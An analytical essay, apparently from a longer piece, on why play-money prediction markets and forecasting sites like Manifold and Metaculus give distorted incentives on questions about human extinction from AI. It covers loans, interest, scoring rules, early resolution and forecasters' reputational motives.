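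Manifold stopped lending when it moved towards cash prizes in 2024, but users were taking daily loans again by mid-2025. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), posted on 10 January, introduced margin loans, which users could request at any time at 0.03% interest a day. A user could owe up to 100% of their net worth, borrow up to 10% of it a day, and borrow up to 5% of it against any one market. Margin loans at first replaced the daily loans, but Manifold soon offered both.

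By April 2026, only paying subscribers could take margin loans. Everyone could still take free daily loans of 1–3% of the value of their positions, depending on their subscription. The limits now depended on equity, which Manifold defines as the value of a user's positions minus what they owe. Users without a subscription could borrow up to 100% of their equity, and top subscribers up to 300%. The limit of 5% per market remained. Loans were available only for public markets that were included in Manifold's rankings, were at least a day old, and had more than ten traders.

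Margin loans are too expensive for long-term bets against extinction. Interest of 0.03% a day adds up to almost 44% over four years, even without compounding, so a trader who financed the whole bet this way would lose mana at any extinction price below about 30%. The free loans are more useful, but a trader with M100,000 in equity can borrow at most M5,000 against any one market. The overall limit also brings back part of the cost of waiting, because a loan against a 2100 market uses up borrowing capacity for decades, while a loan against a market on next month's election uses it for only a few weeks.

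Several users made this complaint in January. Irigi argued that a cap on total loans pushes people towards markets that resolve soon. AnonUser, who had reached the cap, said they had no mana to put into a three-year market offering a return of more than 5%. Since the changes, AnonUser had raised the minimum edge they required before investing from 1.8% to 4%. SimonWestlake disagreed that the subscription requirement would hurt long markets, arguing that margin loans were meant for quick trades and that the free loans were the useful ones for long bets.

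### Loans or interest

Manifold could instead pay traders for waiting, and it briefly did under its January 2026 plan, which paid 5% a year on open positions. Brod had argued for this approach in an essay a few days earlier, using the example of a trader who bets M100 on a fair coin at 50%. The bet resolves in a week, and the trader values mana 1% less for each day they have to wait for it. Without loans or interest, the bet is worth −M6.8 to the trader. Daily loans improve this to −M6.6, and interest of 1% a day improves it to −M0.07. Brod concludes that loans only change when payments happen, so they can't fully compensate an impatient trader unless Manifold lends back the whole stake at once, but interest can if the rate is high enough.

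This conclusion is correct, but the example understates how much loans help on long markets. In one week, Manifold would have lent back less than 7% of the stake. Over four years, the same formulas give a loss of almost the full M100 without loans and about M50 with them. The trader in the example is also very impatient, valuing mana due in a year at less than 3% as much as mana today.

*Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) replied that loans and interest solve different problems. Good traders expect to earn mana by betting, and interest on a long bet doesn't make up for the profits they could have made elsewhere, since they would collect the same interest on a series of short bets. Loans let them use the same mana again. The post still credits interest with most of the compensation people get for waiting, and recommends having both.

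Ziddletwix, a trader with about M2 million, was more sceptical. In a comment on that post, Ziddletwix argued that interest would cost Manifold enormous amounts of mana, while loans lose mana only when an account occasionally ends up owing more than it owns. Ziddletwix also argued that few users are sensitive to small differences in expected value, and that they avoid long-term markets mainly because they get little feedback and Manifold might not be around to pay. On a question about 2100, these problems seem a larger obstacle than the interest rate.

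Another commenter, Sketchy, announced a plan to open a long-term market called "resolves YES", put nearly everything into it and collect the interest. Manifold soon stopped paying interest, partly because more users than it expected had created fake markets to collect it. Manifold also thought that other uses of the same amount of new mana would excite users more, and that interest was less necessary since daily loans had returned.

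Real-money exchanges give some evidence that paying interest is not enough to attract trading to long-term markets. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* notes that Interactive Brokers, a brokerage that offers event contracts, pays interest at slightly below the main US short-term rate, but that long-term markets there and on Kalshi attract little trading. Its author, who works on PlayMoney, a rival play-money site, prefers reputation points for long-term forecasts because they don't lock up capital. Metaculus already uses this approach, which would remove the disadvantage of waiting but not the effect of a low weight.

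Compensating traders for the wait could make prices on extinction questions even worse. The wait distorts the price, but it also limits how far people who ignore the extinction outcome can push it down. If Manifold paid 5% a year for holding NO, and traders could earn 5% elsewhere, a trader with a weight of zero would have no reason to stop selling at 18% and would sell all the way to zero. Loans have the same effect to a lesser degree.

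### A debt that nobody will collect

Martin Randall, who has created Manifold markets about AI risk, suggested that loans could also help people who expect extinction. Someone had objected that a market due to resolve in 2030 would be misleading if humanity might not last that long. Randall thought the distortion was smaller than it seemed, because most people did not expect the world to end before 2030 and would bet normally. Anyone who did could bet freely with Manifold's interest-free loans, expecting never to repay them.

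The loan is a real benefit to someone who puts extinction at 90%, because they expect to repay only M10 of a free M100 loan and can use the mana in the meantime. Cash lenders rarely offer such terms. But the benefit comes from the loan, and the trader can borrow just as easily against a bet on an election, or against NO on extinction. Borrowing against a YES share frees some of the mana spent on it but doesn't make its payout after extinction more valuable. A trader with a weight of zero still loses by holding YES, so Randall's argument is stronger for markets on ordinary events after 2030, which it was about, than for extinction markets.

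People who borrow play money don't always repay it, even when the world doesn't end. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) describes a user who noticed that markets rarely get close to 100%, even when the outcome is certain. The user borrowed heavily from Manifold and other traders, lost the mana betting on Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the Canadian Conservatives, and ended up about M5 million in debt. Manifold can leave such an account with a negative balance, but the user can leave the play-money debt unpaid.

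### Prices that barely change with the deadline

In early 2025, Manifold's prices for AI wiping out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all 12–13%. Each later deadline includes the period before the earlier ones and allows more time for extinction to happen. Taken literally, these prices mean that if humans survive AI until 2060, it has only about a 1% chance of wiping them out in the following 90 years.

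Some people believe something like this. If the main danger is the arrival of the first AI systems that humans can't control, humanity may either go extinct before 2060 or survive that danger for good. But this belief could explain the prices only if it were very widely held, with little allowance for AI arriving late or for a system turning dangerous after decades of safe use.

The cost of waiting explains why nobody corrected the prices, but not why they were equal. A NO share bought when YES is at 12.5% costs 87.5% and returns about 0.4% a year if it pays in 2060, and 0.1% if it pays in 2150. Someone who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would buy NO in the 2060 market only if YES traded above 82%, and in the 2150 market only if YES traded at almost 100%. If these limits had set the prices, YES would have been far more expensive in the later markets. A trader who thought the 2150 price was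 too low also had little reason to raise it, because a correct bet would pay out only after extinction.

Another possible explanation is that these markets act as opinion polls. When Ihor Kendiukhov advertised a collection of markets on AI doom, a commenter warned that traders in many of them could not benefit from a YES resolution, so those markets "effectively serve as mana-weighted polls". People polled on whether AI will wipe out humanity may give much the same answer whatever date the question uses, which would produce the flat prices.

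The phrase is accurate in a fairly precise sense. When two traders take opposite sides at a price of 12%, the YES buyer puts in M12 for every M88 from the NO buyer. If all trades were matched this way at one price, the price would equal the share of the mana bet on YES. A price of 12% could then arise if people certain of extinction held 12% of the mana and people certain of survival held the other 88%, even though nobody thought the probability was 12%. In practice, the relationship is looser because trades happen at many prices and the automated market maker takes part in them. A wealthy trader still has far more influence on the price than a new user with M1,000. Kendiukhov said many of these markets were thinly traded, so one person may have set the price in some of them.

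Traders can also make mana before resolution by predicting what other traders will do. Manifold users call a market with no real payout a "stonk", because its price depends only on what people expect others to pay. A trader might buy YES on extinction by 2100 because they expect alarming AI news next month to bring in more buyers, even if they have a weight of zero and think extinction is almost impossible. A rise in the price would still suggest that people had become more worried, or that traders expected them to, but the price level would be weak evidence of the probability of extinction.

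Extinction markets are most like opinion polls when the deadline is distant, because neither side can expect to collect. Someone who buys NO a year before the deadline, however, has a good chance of being paid. If the market is at 5%, they earn as much as they might elsewhere, so a high probability attracts people who buy NO for profit. YES buyers still have no comparable reward to look forward to, so their bets remain like answers to a poll.

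## Closing dates, resolution dates and questions resolved early

Several dates besides the deadline affect what people can gain by answering an extinction question. They can forecast from when the question opens until it closes. At resolution someone declares the answer, and the site then awards scores or mana. For a question about next month's election, closing, resolution and the awards may all fall within a day or two, but they can also be decades apart. According to an older version of Manifold's help pages, a market can close "days, weeks, or even years" before it resolves. Traders cannot buy or sell during that gap, so their mana stays locked up. The market's creator can reopen trading by setting a later closing date.

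If humans go extinct, an extinction question will probably never be resolved or paid out. A trader called jack joked about this in the description of a Manifold market on extinction before 2030, which gives a condition for resolving NO but none for YES. Martin Randall, who created a similar market about AI, called this misleading. Jack replied that the market should certainly resolve YES if no humans were alive, but that nobody could promise to resolve it that way.

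Question writers can't fix this problem, but they can choose when a question closes and whether it resolves before anyone knows the answer. Both choices change the reward for a given forecast.

### Averaging scores over time

Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over a question's whole scheduled lifetime, so if the question resolves early, the remaining time scores zero. Suppose a question asks whether humans will go extinct within ten years, and a forecaster enters 20% on the first day and never changes it. The table shows the Baseline score they would get.

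| Outcome | Score before resolution | Years at zero | Ten-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction after 1 year | −132 | 9 | −13 |
| Extinction after 3 years | −132 | 7 | −40 |
| Extinction after 9 years | −132 | 1 | −119 |
| Survival | +68 | 0 | +68 |

Only the +68 would ever be paid to anyone.

Metaculus explains the zeros with a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. A landing would resolve the question early, but it can resolve as no only at the end. If the average covered only the time before resolution, forecasters could exploit this by forecasting close to 100% at first and lowering their forecasts later. The early forecasts would make up most of the average if a landing came soon, but little of it if the question ran to 2030.

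The same would happen on the ten-year extinction question. Without the zeros, each year of forecasting would make up a third of the final score if extinction came after three years, but only a tenth if humans survived, which is equivalent to a weight *w* of 10/3. Someone who put the risk at 20%, all of it at the end of year three, and valued all points equally would do best to enter 45% at the start. With the zeros, each year makes up a tenth of the score in either case, so the zeros reduce the penalty for extinction without adding any incentive to understate the risk, provided forecasters keep their forecasts up to date.

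Many people enter a forecast and never come back, and time-averaging gives them a reason to enter less than they believe. The honest answer to "before 2100" falls as the years pass without an extinction, so the best single number for the whole period is lower than the honest number at the start. Let *f* be the average share of the question's lifetime that passes before extinction, if extinction happens. With a constant report *r* and a believed risk *p*, the expected log score is

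*p* · *f* · ln *r* + (1 − *p*) · ln(1 − *r*),

with *w* as an extra factor in the first term if it is not 1. This is the formula for a weight of *f*, so the odds of the best report are *f* times the odds the forecaster believes. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, *f* is one half. A forecaster who believes 20% should then enter 11%, and one who believes 5% should enter 2.6%. If most of the danger comes early, so that *f* is 0.1, the forecaster who believes 5% should enter only 0.5%.

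Few people are likely to work this out, and anyone who updates regularly has no reason to do it. But it gives even someone who cares about points after extinction as much as any others a reason to answer low, and it compounds with a low weight. If *w* and *f* are both one half, someone who believes the probability is 5% will report 1.3%.

### The spot score

Metaculus also calculates spot scores, which count only the forecast standing at one moment, by default when the site first reveals the community prediction. For jzima's question about extinction before 2100, that was 13 November 2017, one day after the question opened. About 1,800 people have entered a forecast, but only those who had one standing on that day can get a spot score. If humans survive, Metaculus will calculate those scores in 2100 from forecasts made 82 years earlier.

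The spot score therefore gives today's forecasters no incentive to be honest or dishonest. A spot date in the near future would be more useful. How long a forecast stands does not affect a spot score, so people who forecast only once would no longer have a reason to enter half their real estimate. They would still have a reason to forecast too low if they placed little value on points after extinction.

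### Closing long before resolution

An early closing date has a similar effect. Suppose the ten-year question closed after one year but still resolved after ten. Metaculus would average scores over the first year only, so a constant forecast of 20% would score −132 instead of −40 if extinction came in year three. Someone who believed the probability of extinction was 20%, spread evenly over the decade, and never updated their forecast would get the best expected score by entering 19%, compared with 11% if the question stayed open throughout.

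The closing date doesn't affect who is alive at resolution, so *w* stays the same. In Linch and Pablo's argument about the "lowest possible probability" joke, the chance of being alive to enjoy the points depended on when Metaculus would award them, and closing the 2100 question tomorrow wouldn't change that date.

Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) asks when the last human will die. It closes in 2250 and resolves in 2300, which is an unusually long gap. If the last human died in 2270, the forecasts would be scored over their full 228 years. If the last human died in late 2045, which was the community's median answer at one point, about nine tenths of that period would count as zero. People in the 2260s couldn't revise their forecasts, even if AI had become much safer or more dangerous since the question closed.

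Whatever its closing date, the question has an answer only if AI causes human extinction. If humanity survives until 2300, Metaculus would presumably cancel the question. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to receive the scores. On the ordinary 2100 question, a forecaster who wants only points they can enjoy should enter 0.1%. On this one, the same forecaster has no reason to prefer any date to another. The rewards therefore don't bias the answers toward earlier or later dates, but they also don't encourage anyone to think carefully about them.

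### Decades without feedback

A proper scoring rule can still reward honesty when the wait for an answer is long. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that these rules work even if the chance of ever checking the answer is small, provided that chance is the same whichever answer is correct. Lehmann gives the example of an expert who estimates the risk that a firm will go bankrupt next quarter and is paid by that firm afterwards. The wait is only three months, but the expert has a strong incentive to say zero because a bankrupt firm might not be able to pay.

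A long wait makes updating hardly worth the trouble. Suppose someone's estimate of the risk before 2100 rises from 1% to 5%, and they take a year to change their forecast. If they give points after extinction a weight of 1, the delay lowers their expected score by about 0.07 Baseline points, which is little reason to spend an hour reading for an update.

The question on the date of AI-caused extinction has had little new activity. Between two readings, the number of forecasters rose from 67 to 71, and the median moved from November 2045 to February 2046. The range containing the middle half of the forecast also barely changed, from 2033–2089 to 2033–2086. Forecasters' beliefs may have been stable, or few of them may have returned to the question.

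Forecasters also learn very little from each year that passes without extinction. In 2017, one person might have put the risk of extinction before 2100 at 5% and another at 1%, both spreading it evenly over time. After nine years of human survival, an observer who initially thought they were equally likely to be right would favour the 1% forecast by only 50.1% to 49.9%. People forecasting extinction may never get a result that changes how they forecast, unlike election forecasters, who find out within weeks whether they were overconfident.

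### A market that nobody wins

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction from AI highly likely, tried to avoid the payment problem by ending a market early. His Manifold market is about whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, but it resolves N/A at the start of 2027 if humans are still alive. Traders can profit before then by betting on how the price will change. For example, someone who buys YES at 13% and sells at 26% doubles the mana they put in. According to the market's description, any profit or loss would be "reflected in your current wealth".

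That is true only until the market resolves. According to Manifold's FAQ, an N/A resolution returns everyone's stakes and takes back any profit they made by selling shares, even if this leaves them with a negative balance. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, which dates from the site's early days, already described N/A as reversing every transaction, including profits from sales.

A trader who turned M100 into M200 would lose the extra M100 in January 2027, but if they had invested it elsewhere at 5% for a year, they would keep the M5 it earned. A trader who lost M100 would get it back. In effect, the losers lend the winners mana interest-free until 2027, and the traders compete for whatever the winners can earn with it. The winners may also enjoy having a larger balance on their profile until then.

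Some traders probably thought the profits were permanent. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, the user dreev wrote that taking back the profits of people who have already sold "invariably surprises people". Traders who made this mistake had the incentive that Yudkowsky intended. But dreev also argued that people put less work into making a price accurate if they think the market might resolve N/A, as Yudkowsky's market is meant to unless humanity dies out first.

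Yudkowsky may not be able to carry out the plan. According to the guide, creators could cancel their own markets by resolving them N/A, but the FAQ now says that only moderators and staff can do this and that creators shouldn't count on it. A moderator may have to approve the resolution, which was less than a month away in early December 2026.

Manifold also lets creators resolve a market to a percentage, which would make the profits permanent. If Yudkowsky's market resolved at 30%, each YES share would pay M0.30 and each NO share M0.70. Someone who had bought YES at 13% would more than double their mana. Resolving a market to its last price would reward people for predicting price movements, but it creates other problems.

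### What the price should be at an early date

Consider the best case, in which the price at the early date is exactly the probability that well-informed people would then give. As with other bets that extinction would cancel, traders with a weight of zero should pay the probability conditional on surviving until payment, which here means the early date. If *p* is the total risk and *a* is the part that falls before the early date, this is

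(*p* − *a*)/(1 − *a*).

If the risk of extinction before 2030 is 13% and one percentage point of it falls before 2027, when the question resolves early, the price should be 0.12/0.99, or 12.1%, so little information is lost. But if half the risk falls before the early date, the price should be only 7%. An early date works best when little of the risk comes before it, and a market on extinction this year would have to resolve within weeks to be of much use.

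Yudkowsky made a related point about Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, an ordinary market that stood at 5%. Yudkowsky commented that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone, so the market was really about the narrower possibility that AI would kill half a billion people "without disrupting Manifold settlement". A trader who puts a high probability on extinction could therefore still sell YES at 5%.

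### Paying traders on the last price

The best case assumes that the last price is accurate, but nothing makes it accurate when the market pays on that price. Lehmann calls such a market "a bubble without a fundamental value". In an ordinary market, someone who thinks 13% is too high can buy NO and wait for the outcome. If the market pays on its last price, they profit only if other people later agree with them, as with the "stonks" that Manifold users trade. If everyone expects a last price of 20%, they will trade until the price is 20%, making the expectation correct. The same is true of 2% or 60%.

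The final minutes would be especially easy to exploit. A trader who pushed the price from 13% to 20% just before the end would pay about 16.5% on average for shares that would then be worth 20%. Pushing the price down by buying NO would be just as profitable. Dreev described this risk for a market that resolves to its own price if its creator decides not to buy a virtual-reality headset. Anyone with enough mana to hold the price at 1% would make a guaranteed profit. Dreev guessed that few people would try this, because the creator might buy the headset and the market would then resolve to the real outcome. An extinction market that always resolves early would not have this safeguard.

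One way to protect the last price is to end the market at a random time, so that nobody knows when to push the price just before the close. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij proposed such a market and argued that people would trade honestly in it, partly because they generally prefer to tell the truth and have no obvious better strategy. Ahlstrom-Vij tested this in an experiment in *Self-resolving Information Markets* and found that markets that did not resolve to an outside outcome were practically as accurate as ordinary ones.

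According to Lehmann's account of the experiment, participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn. Each saw some draws and watched the price while trading play money, and the best trader got a small cash bonus. Lehmann points out that very few participants passed the comprehension check, so participants may not have realised that the two kinds of market paid differently. If they traded honestly because they thought the urn would decide their winnings, the result is weak evidence about experienced Manifold users, who would know that the urn wouldn't decide them.

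An earlier experiment by Slamka and colleagues (2012), which Lehmann also reviews, compared an ordinary market with three others. One paid on its last price at a fixed time, another on its last price at a random time, and the third on its average price over its life. All three were slightly less accurate than the ordinary market. But the study had only 78 participants, and on yes/no questions the three markets did no better than chance, so the participants may have had no relevant knowledge.

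Researchers once had to use this method with real traders, in markets on which psychology experiments would replicate. The replications took much longer than planned, so the researchers paid everyone based on the final prices. Those prices were right about 75% of the results, and no participant objected. However, the traders had set those prices expecting to be paid based on the real results.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a more elaborate design, meant to give traders a reason to be honest even when they know the outcome will never be checked. People forecast one after another, and each can see all the earlier forecasts. After every forecast, the market has a fixed chance of ending. The last few people get a flat fee. Everyone else is paid according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one, which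 stands in for the truth because the final forecaster has seen the most information.

If the previous forecast was *q*₀, a person enters *q*, and the final forecast is *r*, their payment is proportional to

*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)).

Someone who raises a forecast from 5% to 10% earns 0.021 if the final forecast is 10% and loses 0.017 if it is 5%. If everyone repeats 5%, they all earn zero because nobody has moved the forecast, so forecasters gain nothing by agreeing on a number in advance and sticking to it.

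Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is then an equilibrium, so nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The market could also finish within days, so almost none of the extinction risk would fall before payment. But the proof assumes that everyone starts from the same probability and differs only in the information they have received since. It also assumes that, given the true outcome, each person's information is independent of everyone else's. Neither assumption fits extinction well. Yudkowsky and a sceptic may have read the same arguments and still disagree by a factor of a hundred. A sceptic who expects the last forecaster to be alarmed has a reason to forecast high.

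### 13% against 5%

In early 2025, Yudkowsky's market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030 was at 13%. Martin Randall's ordinary market on the same question, which unlike Yudkowsky's runs until the deadline, was at 5%. The incentives should produce this difference, because NO shares pay a profit at the end only in Randall's market. If 13% were the traders' real belief and nothing else differed between the two markets, a price of 5% would imply a weight *w* of about 0.35.

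The gap could also mean that Yudkowsky's price was too high. The return on NO in Randall's market was low, but it gave people who thought the risk was negligible some reason to push the price down. In Yudkowsky's market, a NO share cost M0.87 and would return M0.87 in 2027. Someone who was certain that AI wouldn't wipe out humanity could gain only if other traders lowered the price before then. Removing the payment for NO removes the incentive to understate the risk, but also much of the incentive to correct a price that is too high.

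The two markets may have attracted different traders. People who find Yudkowsky's arguments persuasive are more likely to come across his market, and they would pay more for YES whatever the rules. They may know more about AI risk than the average Manifold user, in which case 13% could be the better estimate, or they may just be more worried.

Prices on Manifold can differ this much even when the rules are the same. In about 2023, jack's market on extinction from any cause before 2030 was priced below Randall's market on extinction from AI by the same date. These prices are inconsistent as probabilities, since extinction from any cause includes extinction from AI. Both were ordinary markets that paid at the deadline, so their resolution dates can't explain the difference. Jack was not surprised. He blamed the poor incentives for betting on extinction and the conjunction fallacy, the tendency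 to judge a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it.

A single trader can also have a large effect. In 2023, a Manifold market on AI wiping out humanity before 2030 stood at 25%. A Manifold staff member defended the price as reasonably representative of users' beliefs, but was mainly concerned about its accuracy because of how many YES shares one user, Catnee, held.

Another market from early 2025, which copied Yudkowsky's approach, gave a 32% chance of human extinction if someone developed artificial superintelligence by 2030. If AI could wipe out humanity only by becoming superintelligent, Yudkowsky's 13% would be consistent with a 41% chance of superintelligence by 2030, and Randall's 5% with a 16% chance. Neither figure is absurd, so this comparison doesn't settle which price was better. The copy probably also attracted many of the same traders as the original.

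Longer markets have changed little since then. In June 2026, a listing credited to Dillard in *Manifold Creator* showed a market on AI wiping out humanity before 2100 at 14%, with 814 traders. Manifold's price for that deadline had been 12–13% in early 2025. The market in the listing was an ordinary one, so we can't tell from its price whether early resolution makes a difference. A better test would compare the prices at which the same people would trade in both kinds of market.

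### Forecasts of forecasts

A site could ask what probability people will give in five years to a nuclear war by 2100, rather than whether the war will happen. When that question resolves, the site could ask what people will say five years later, and so on until 2100. This would turn a forecast over many decades into a series of short ones, each with a reward that most forecasters would live to receive.

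The idea relies on the rule that the probability people give today should equal the one they expect, on average, to give later. People who expect to think in five years that the risk is 15% should already think it is about 15%, because otherwise they are ignoring something they expect to learn. But the rule applies to a person's own future beliefs, and the chain rewards them for predicting other people's. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% but expects the public to go on saying 2% does best by entering 2%.

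*Iterative Prediction Markets* proposes a chain of yearly markets to spare traders a long wait. Its example is a market on whether anyone will discover faster-than-light travel before 2030, with NO priced at 90%. Traders in 2024 would bet on whether the 2025 market will lean towards YES or NO, traders in 2025 would bet on the 2026 market, and so on until the last market resolves on the real outcome. It also suggests that software could create such markets every month.

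A commenter objected that this would destroy information about anything unlikely. Suppose the last market is on whether a die will land on six. Its price will be about 17%, which leans towards NO, so every earlier market should be at 0%. If the last market put the risk of extinction at 10%, the earlier ones should also be at 0%.

The obvious fix is to resolve each market to the next one's price instead. The commenter replied that the price would then creep up each year, from 90% to 91% and eventually to 100%. This is correct if traders want a return on their mana, and it undermines the chain's main purpose. Suppose everyone is sure that humans will survive the next four years, and each trader wants to earn 5% a year. Traders will pay up to 95.2% for NO in the final yearly market, 90.7% in the one before, and 82.3% in the first of the four. The price of extinction in that first market is then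 17.7%, the same as in a single four-year market. The chain would let traders collect their profit every year, which might attract more of them, but it wouldn't make the price more accurate.

Extinction adds a more serious problem, because traders in each link of the chain are rewarded only if humans survive to the end of that link. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, spread evenly over the next 75 years, and nobody learns anything new about it. With a single five-year link, traders who consider only the outcomes in which they survive predict what people will say in five years. People answering honestly will then say 9.4%, which is close to 10%. With a chain of five-year links, traders in the last link predict what people will say after 70 years of survival. Only five years of risk will be left by then, so the honest answer will be 0.7%. Traders in every earlier link predict that same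 0.7%, so today's price is also 0.7%.

If the chain of markets ends in an ordinary extinction market, traders who place no value on mana after extinction will push that last market to zero, and traders in the earlier markets will predict zero too.

The person who described the nuclear version suggested also asking whether a nuclear war would happen in the next five years. This would capture the risk that each link leaves out, because people could still collect their winnings after most nuclear wars. The extra question doesn't help with extinction, since a question about extinction in the next five years has the same payment problem as one about 2100. A site could instead ask what people at each future date will say about the five years after it, and combine the answers. In the example, the fifteen answers would range from 0.67% to 0.74% and combine to the full 10%. Those future opinions would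 still need to be honest, and there would be no outcome on which to base payments to the last people in each chain.

Manifold already has a market that works like a single link, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, which asks whether the median respondent in the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI will give more than 5% to such outcomes. It stood at 69%, with 49 traders. The traders can expect to be alive when the survey comes out, so they have the usual incentive to predict it well. But the 69% is a forecast of the experts' answers, and the market gives the experts no incentive to answer honestly.

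## Status, audience and honesty among forecasters

People who answer an extinction question may gain or lose standing with others as soon as they give a number, and they can enjoy any standing they gain whatever happens to humanity later. On the 2100 question, standing could easily matter more than the score. Pablo estimates that a user has about a one in 10,000 chance of being able to enjoy points awarded in 2100, so one upvote today may be worth more than all the points at stake.

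### A reward that arrives today

Standing can affect a forecast only if other people know who made it. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) points out that users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, can see each other's probabilities. Metaculus shows a histogram of forecasts without names, so users gain or lose standing mainly by stating their forecasts in comments or elsewhere. Manifold traders can see who holds YES and NO shares.

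An audience that dislikes high numbers can lower the forecast even of someone who gives points after extinction a weight of 1. Suppose every percentage point they enter costs them the same amount of approval, and let *a* be the cost of going from 0% to 100%, in the same units as the log score. They choose the report *r* that maximises

*p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*) − *ar*,

which means that the best report satisfies

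*p* − *r* = *ar*(1 − *r*).

If *a* is 1, each percentage point reported hurts the forecaster as much as losing about 1.4 Baseline points, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% will report 5.1%. If *a* is 10, the same forecaster will report 0.9%. If the audience instead rewarded high numbers at the *a* = 1 rate, the forecaster would report 32%.

Forecasters can receive approval immediately, whereas extinction would prevent them from collecting a later reward. But someone who cared only about approval would give whatever forecast their audience liked best, regardless of what they believed. Immediate approval therefore encourages honesty only if the audience can distinguish a well-founded forecast from a popular one.

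### Motives that push forecasts up or down

The table lists the main motives that a score does not capture. For most of them, there is no direct evidence from people forecasting extinction.

| Motive | Effect on the forecast | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blame for a false alarm | Down | Conjecture |
| Looking sober to other forecasters | Down | Conjecture |
| Showing concern, or loyalty to a worried community | Up | Conjecture |
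| Persuading people to act | Up | Conjecture, though stock analysts show a similar bias |
| Staying near the community prediction | Towards the middle | Theory, with mixed results from economic forecasts |
| Enjoying having gamed the system | Down | Testimony from active Metaculus users |

People who predict extinction may later have to explain why it didn't happen, while people who wrongly dismiss the risk will never be criticized for it, because nobody will be left to do so. But if a catastrophe killed a large part of humanity and not everyone, the survivors might well blame those who had called the risk negligible.

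A fair audience would not blame most pessimists much. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and an observer initially thinks they are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives, the observer should favour the lower forecast by only 52% to 48%. If the first person had said 90%, the observer should favour the lower forecast by 91% to 9%. But many people will remember only that someone warned of extinction and that it didn't happen.

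A high forecast can also attract criticism long before the deadline. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the risk of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people treated the statement as a communications gaffe or as fear marketing ahead of the company's stock market listing. Alarm can bring attention as well as criticism. Hubinger was backing a former colleague, Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post had drawn more than 110 million views. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and he remains one of the most respected people in the field.

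Which probability of extinction seems reasonable depends on the audience. Axios noted that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while most people would never board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. A Metaculus user might lose standing with friends who work on AI safety by entering 0.1%, or with friends who find the subject silly by entering 10%. Nobody has measured either effect, and the two could partly cancel out in the community prediction.

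Forecasters may also want to change what other people do. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of an Ebola outbreak, where the forecast that leads to the fewest deaths may not be the most accurate one. Financial forecasting offers better evidence of this kind of bias. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011), a review of research on forecasters' incentives, cites a finding that more optimistic stock analysts had more successful careers than equally accurate colleagues. Their employers had business reasons to prefer optimism. A research group that raises money to prevent extinction could have a similar reason to prefer pessimism, but this is conjecture and would not apply to most Metaculus users.

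### When the audience never sees the outcome

In *Reputational cheap talk*, the economists Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) showed that people who forecast in order to look well informed usually don't forecast honestly, even though an honest forecast is the most accurate one.

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and a forecaster has equally reliable private evidence pointing to 4%. The honest forecast is 3%, and an audience that expects honesty will infer from it that the private evidence pointed to 4%. But the forecaster thinks growth will probably be 3%, so they would look better informed if the audience thought their evidence pointed to 3%. They can create that impression by forecasting 2.5%. A sensible audience will eventually stop taking such forecasts at face value. Ottaviani (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, found that once the audience correctly anticipates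 how forecasters behave, forecasts become imprecise instead of biased. They may then reveal only whether the private evidence was above or below what everyone expected.

The problem is worse for unlikely events. In the simplest version of Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, an expert has evidence pointing to one of two outcomes, and the audience later compares the expert's report with what happened. If the audience initially puts the chance of extinction at 10%, the expert will report evidence for extinction only if such evidence is right at least 90% of the time. The threshold rises to 99% if the audience puts the chance at 1%. Below the threshold, the expert is more likely to look good by predicting survival, even after seeing evidence of danger.

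This result assumes that the audience will see the outcome, whichever it is. If the audience can check the report only after survival, predicting survival always looks better, so the expert would predict it unless catastrophe were certain. The audience would then learn nothing from the report. The model also assumes that the report does not affect the outcome. But a warning might persuade people to prevent the catastrophe, and it would then look like a false alarm.

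Most people who judge a forecaster on a question about 2100 will never learn the answer. Marinovic and colleagues argue that, in that situation, forecasters who care only about reputation would repeat what everyone already believes, because disagreeing could reveal that their private evidence was unreliable. On Metaculus, the obvious number to repeat is the visible community prediction.

A model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, which Marinovic and colleagues also discuss, is an important exception. If forecasters know how good their own information is and the audience judges them only on what they say, they exaggerate, because people with better information tend to hold more extreme views. A Metaculus user could therefore try to impress others by moving away from the community prediction instead of towards it. With the community prediction at 1%, there is much more room to move up than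 down.

In a related theory of why people might copy each other, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers can protect their reputations by imitating other managers' investments and ignoring their own information. In their model, two managers choose in turn, and the labour market judges them on their choices and the resulting profits. Good managers tend to receive similar information, so a second manager who disagrees with the first risks making both look incompetent. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that imitation usually arises even without this similarity, because the first manager's choice changes what the second expects to happen.

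Forecasters could have a stronger incentive to imitate each other on an extinction question than investment managers do, because a manager who disagreed with everyone can later be proved right by the returns. An audience that never sees the outcome can only compare forecasters with each other, so it may treat agreement as its main evidence of competence.

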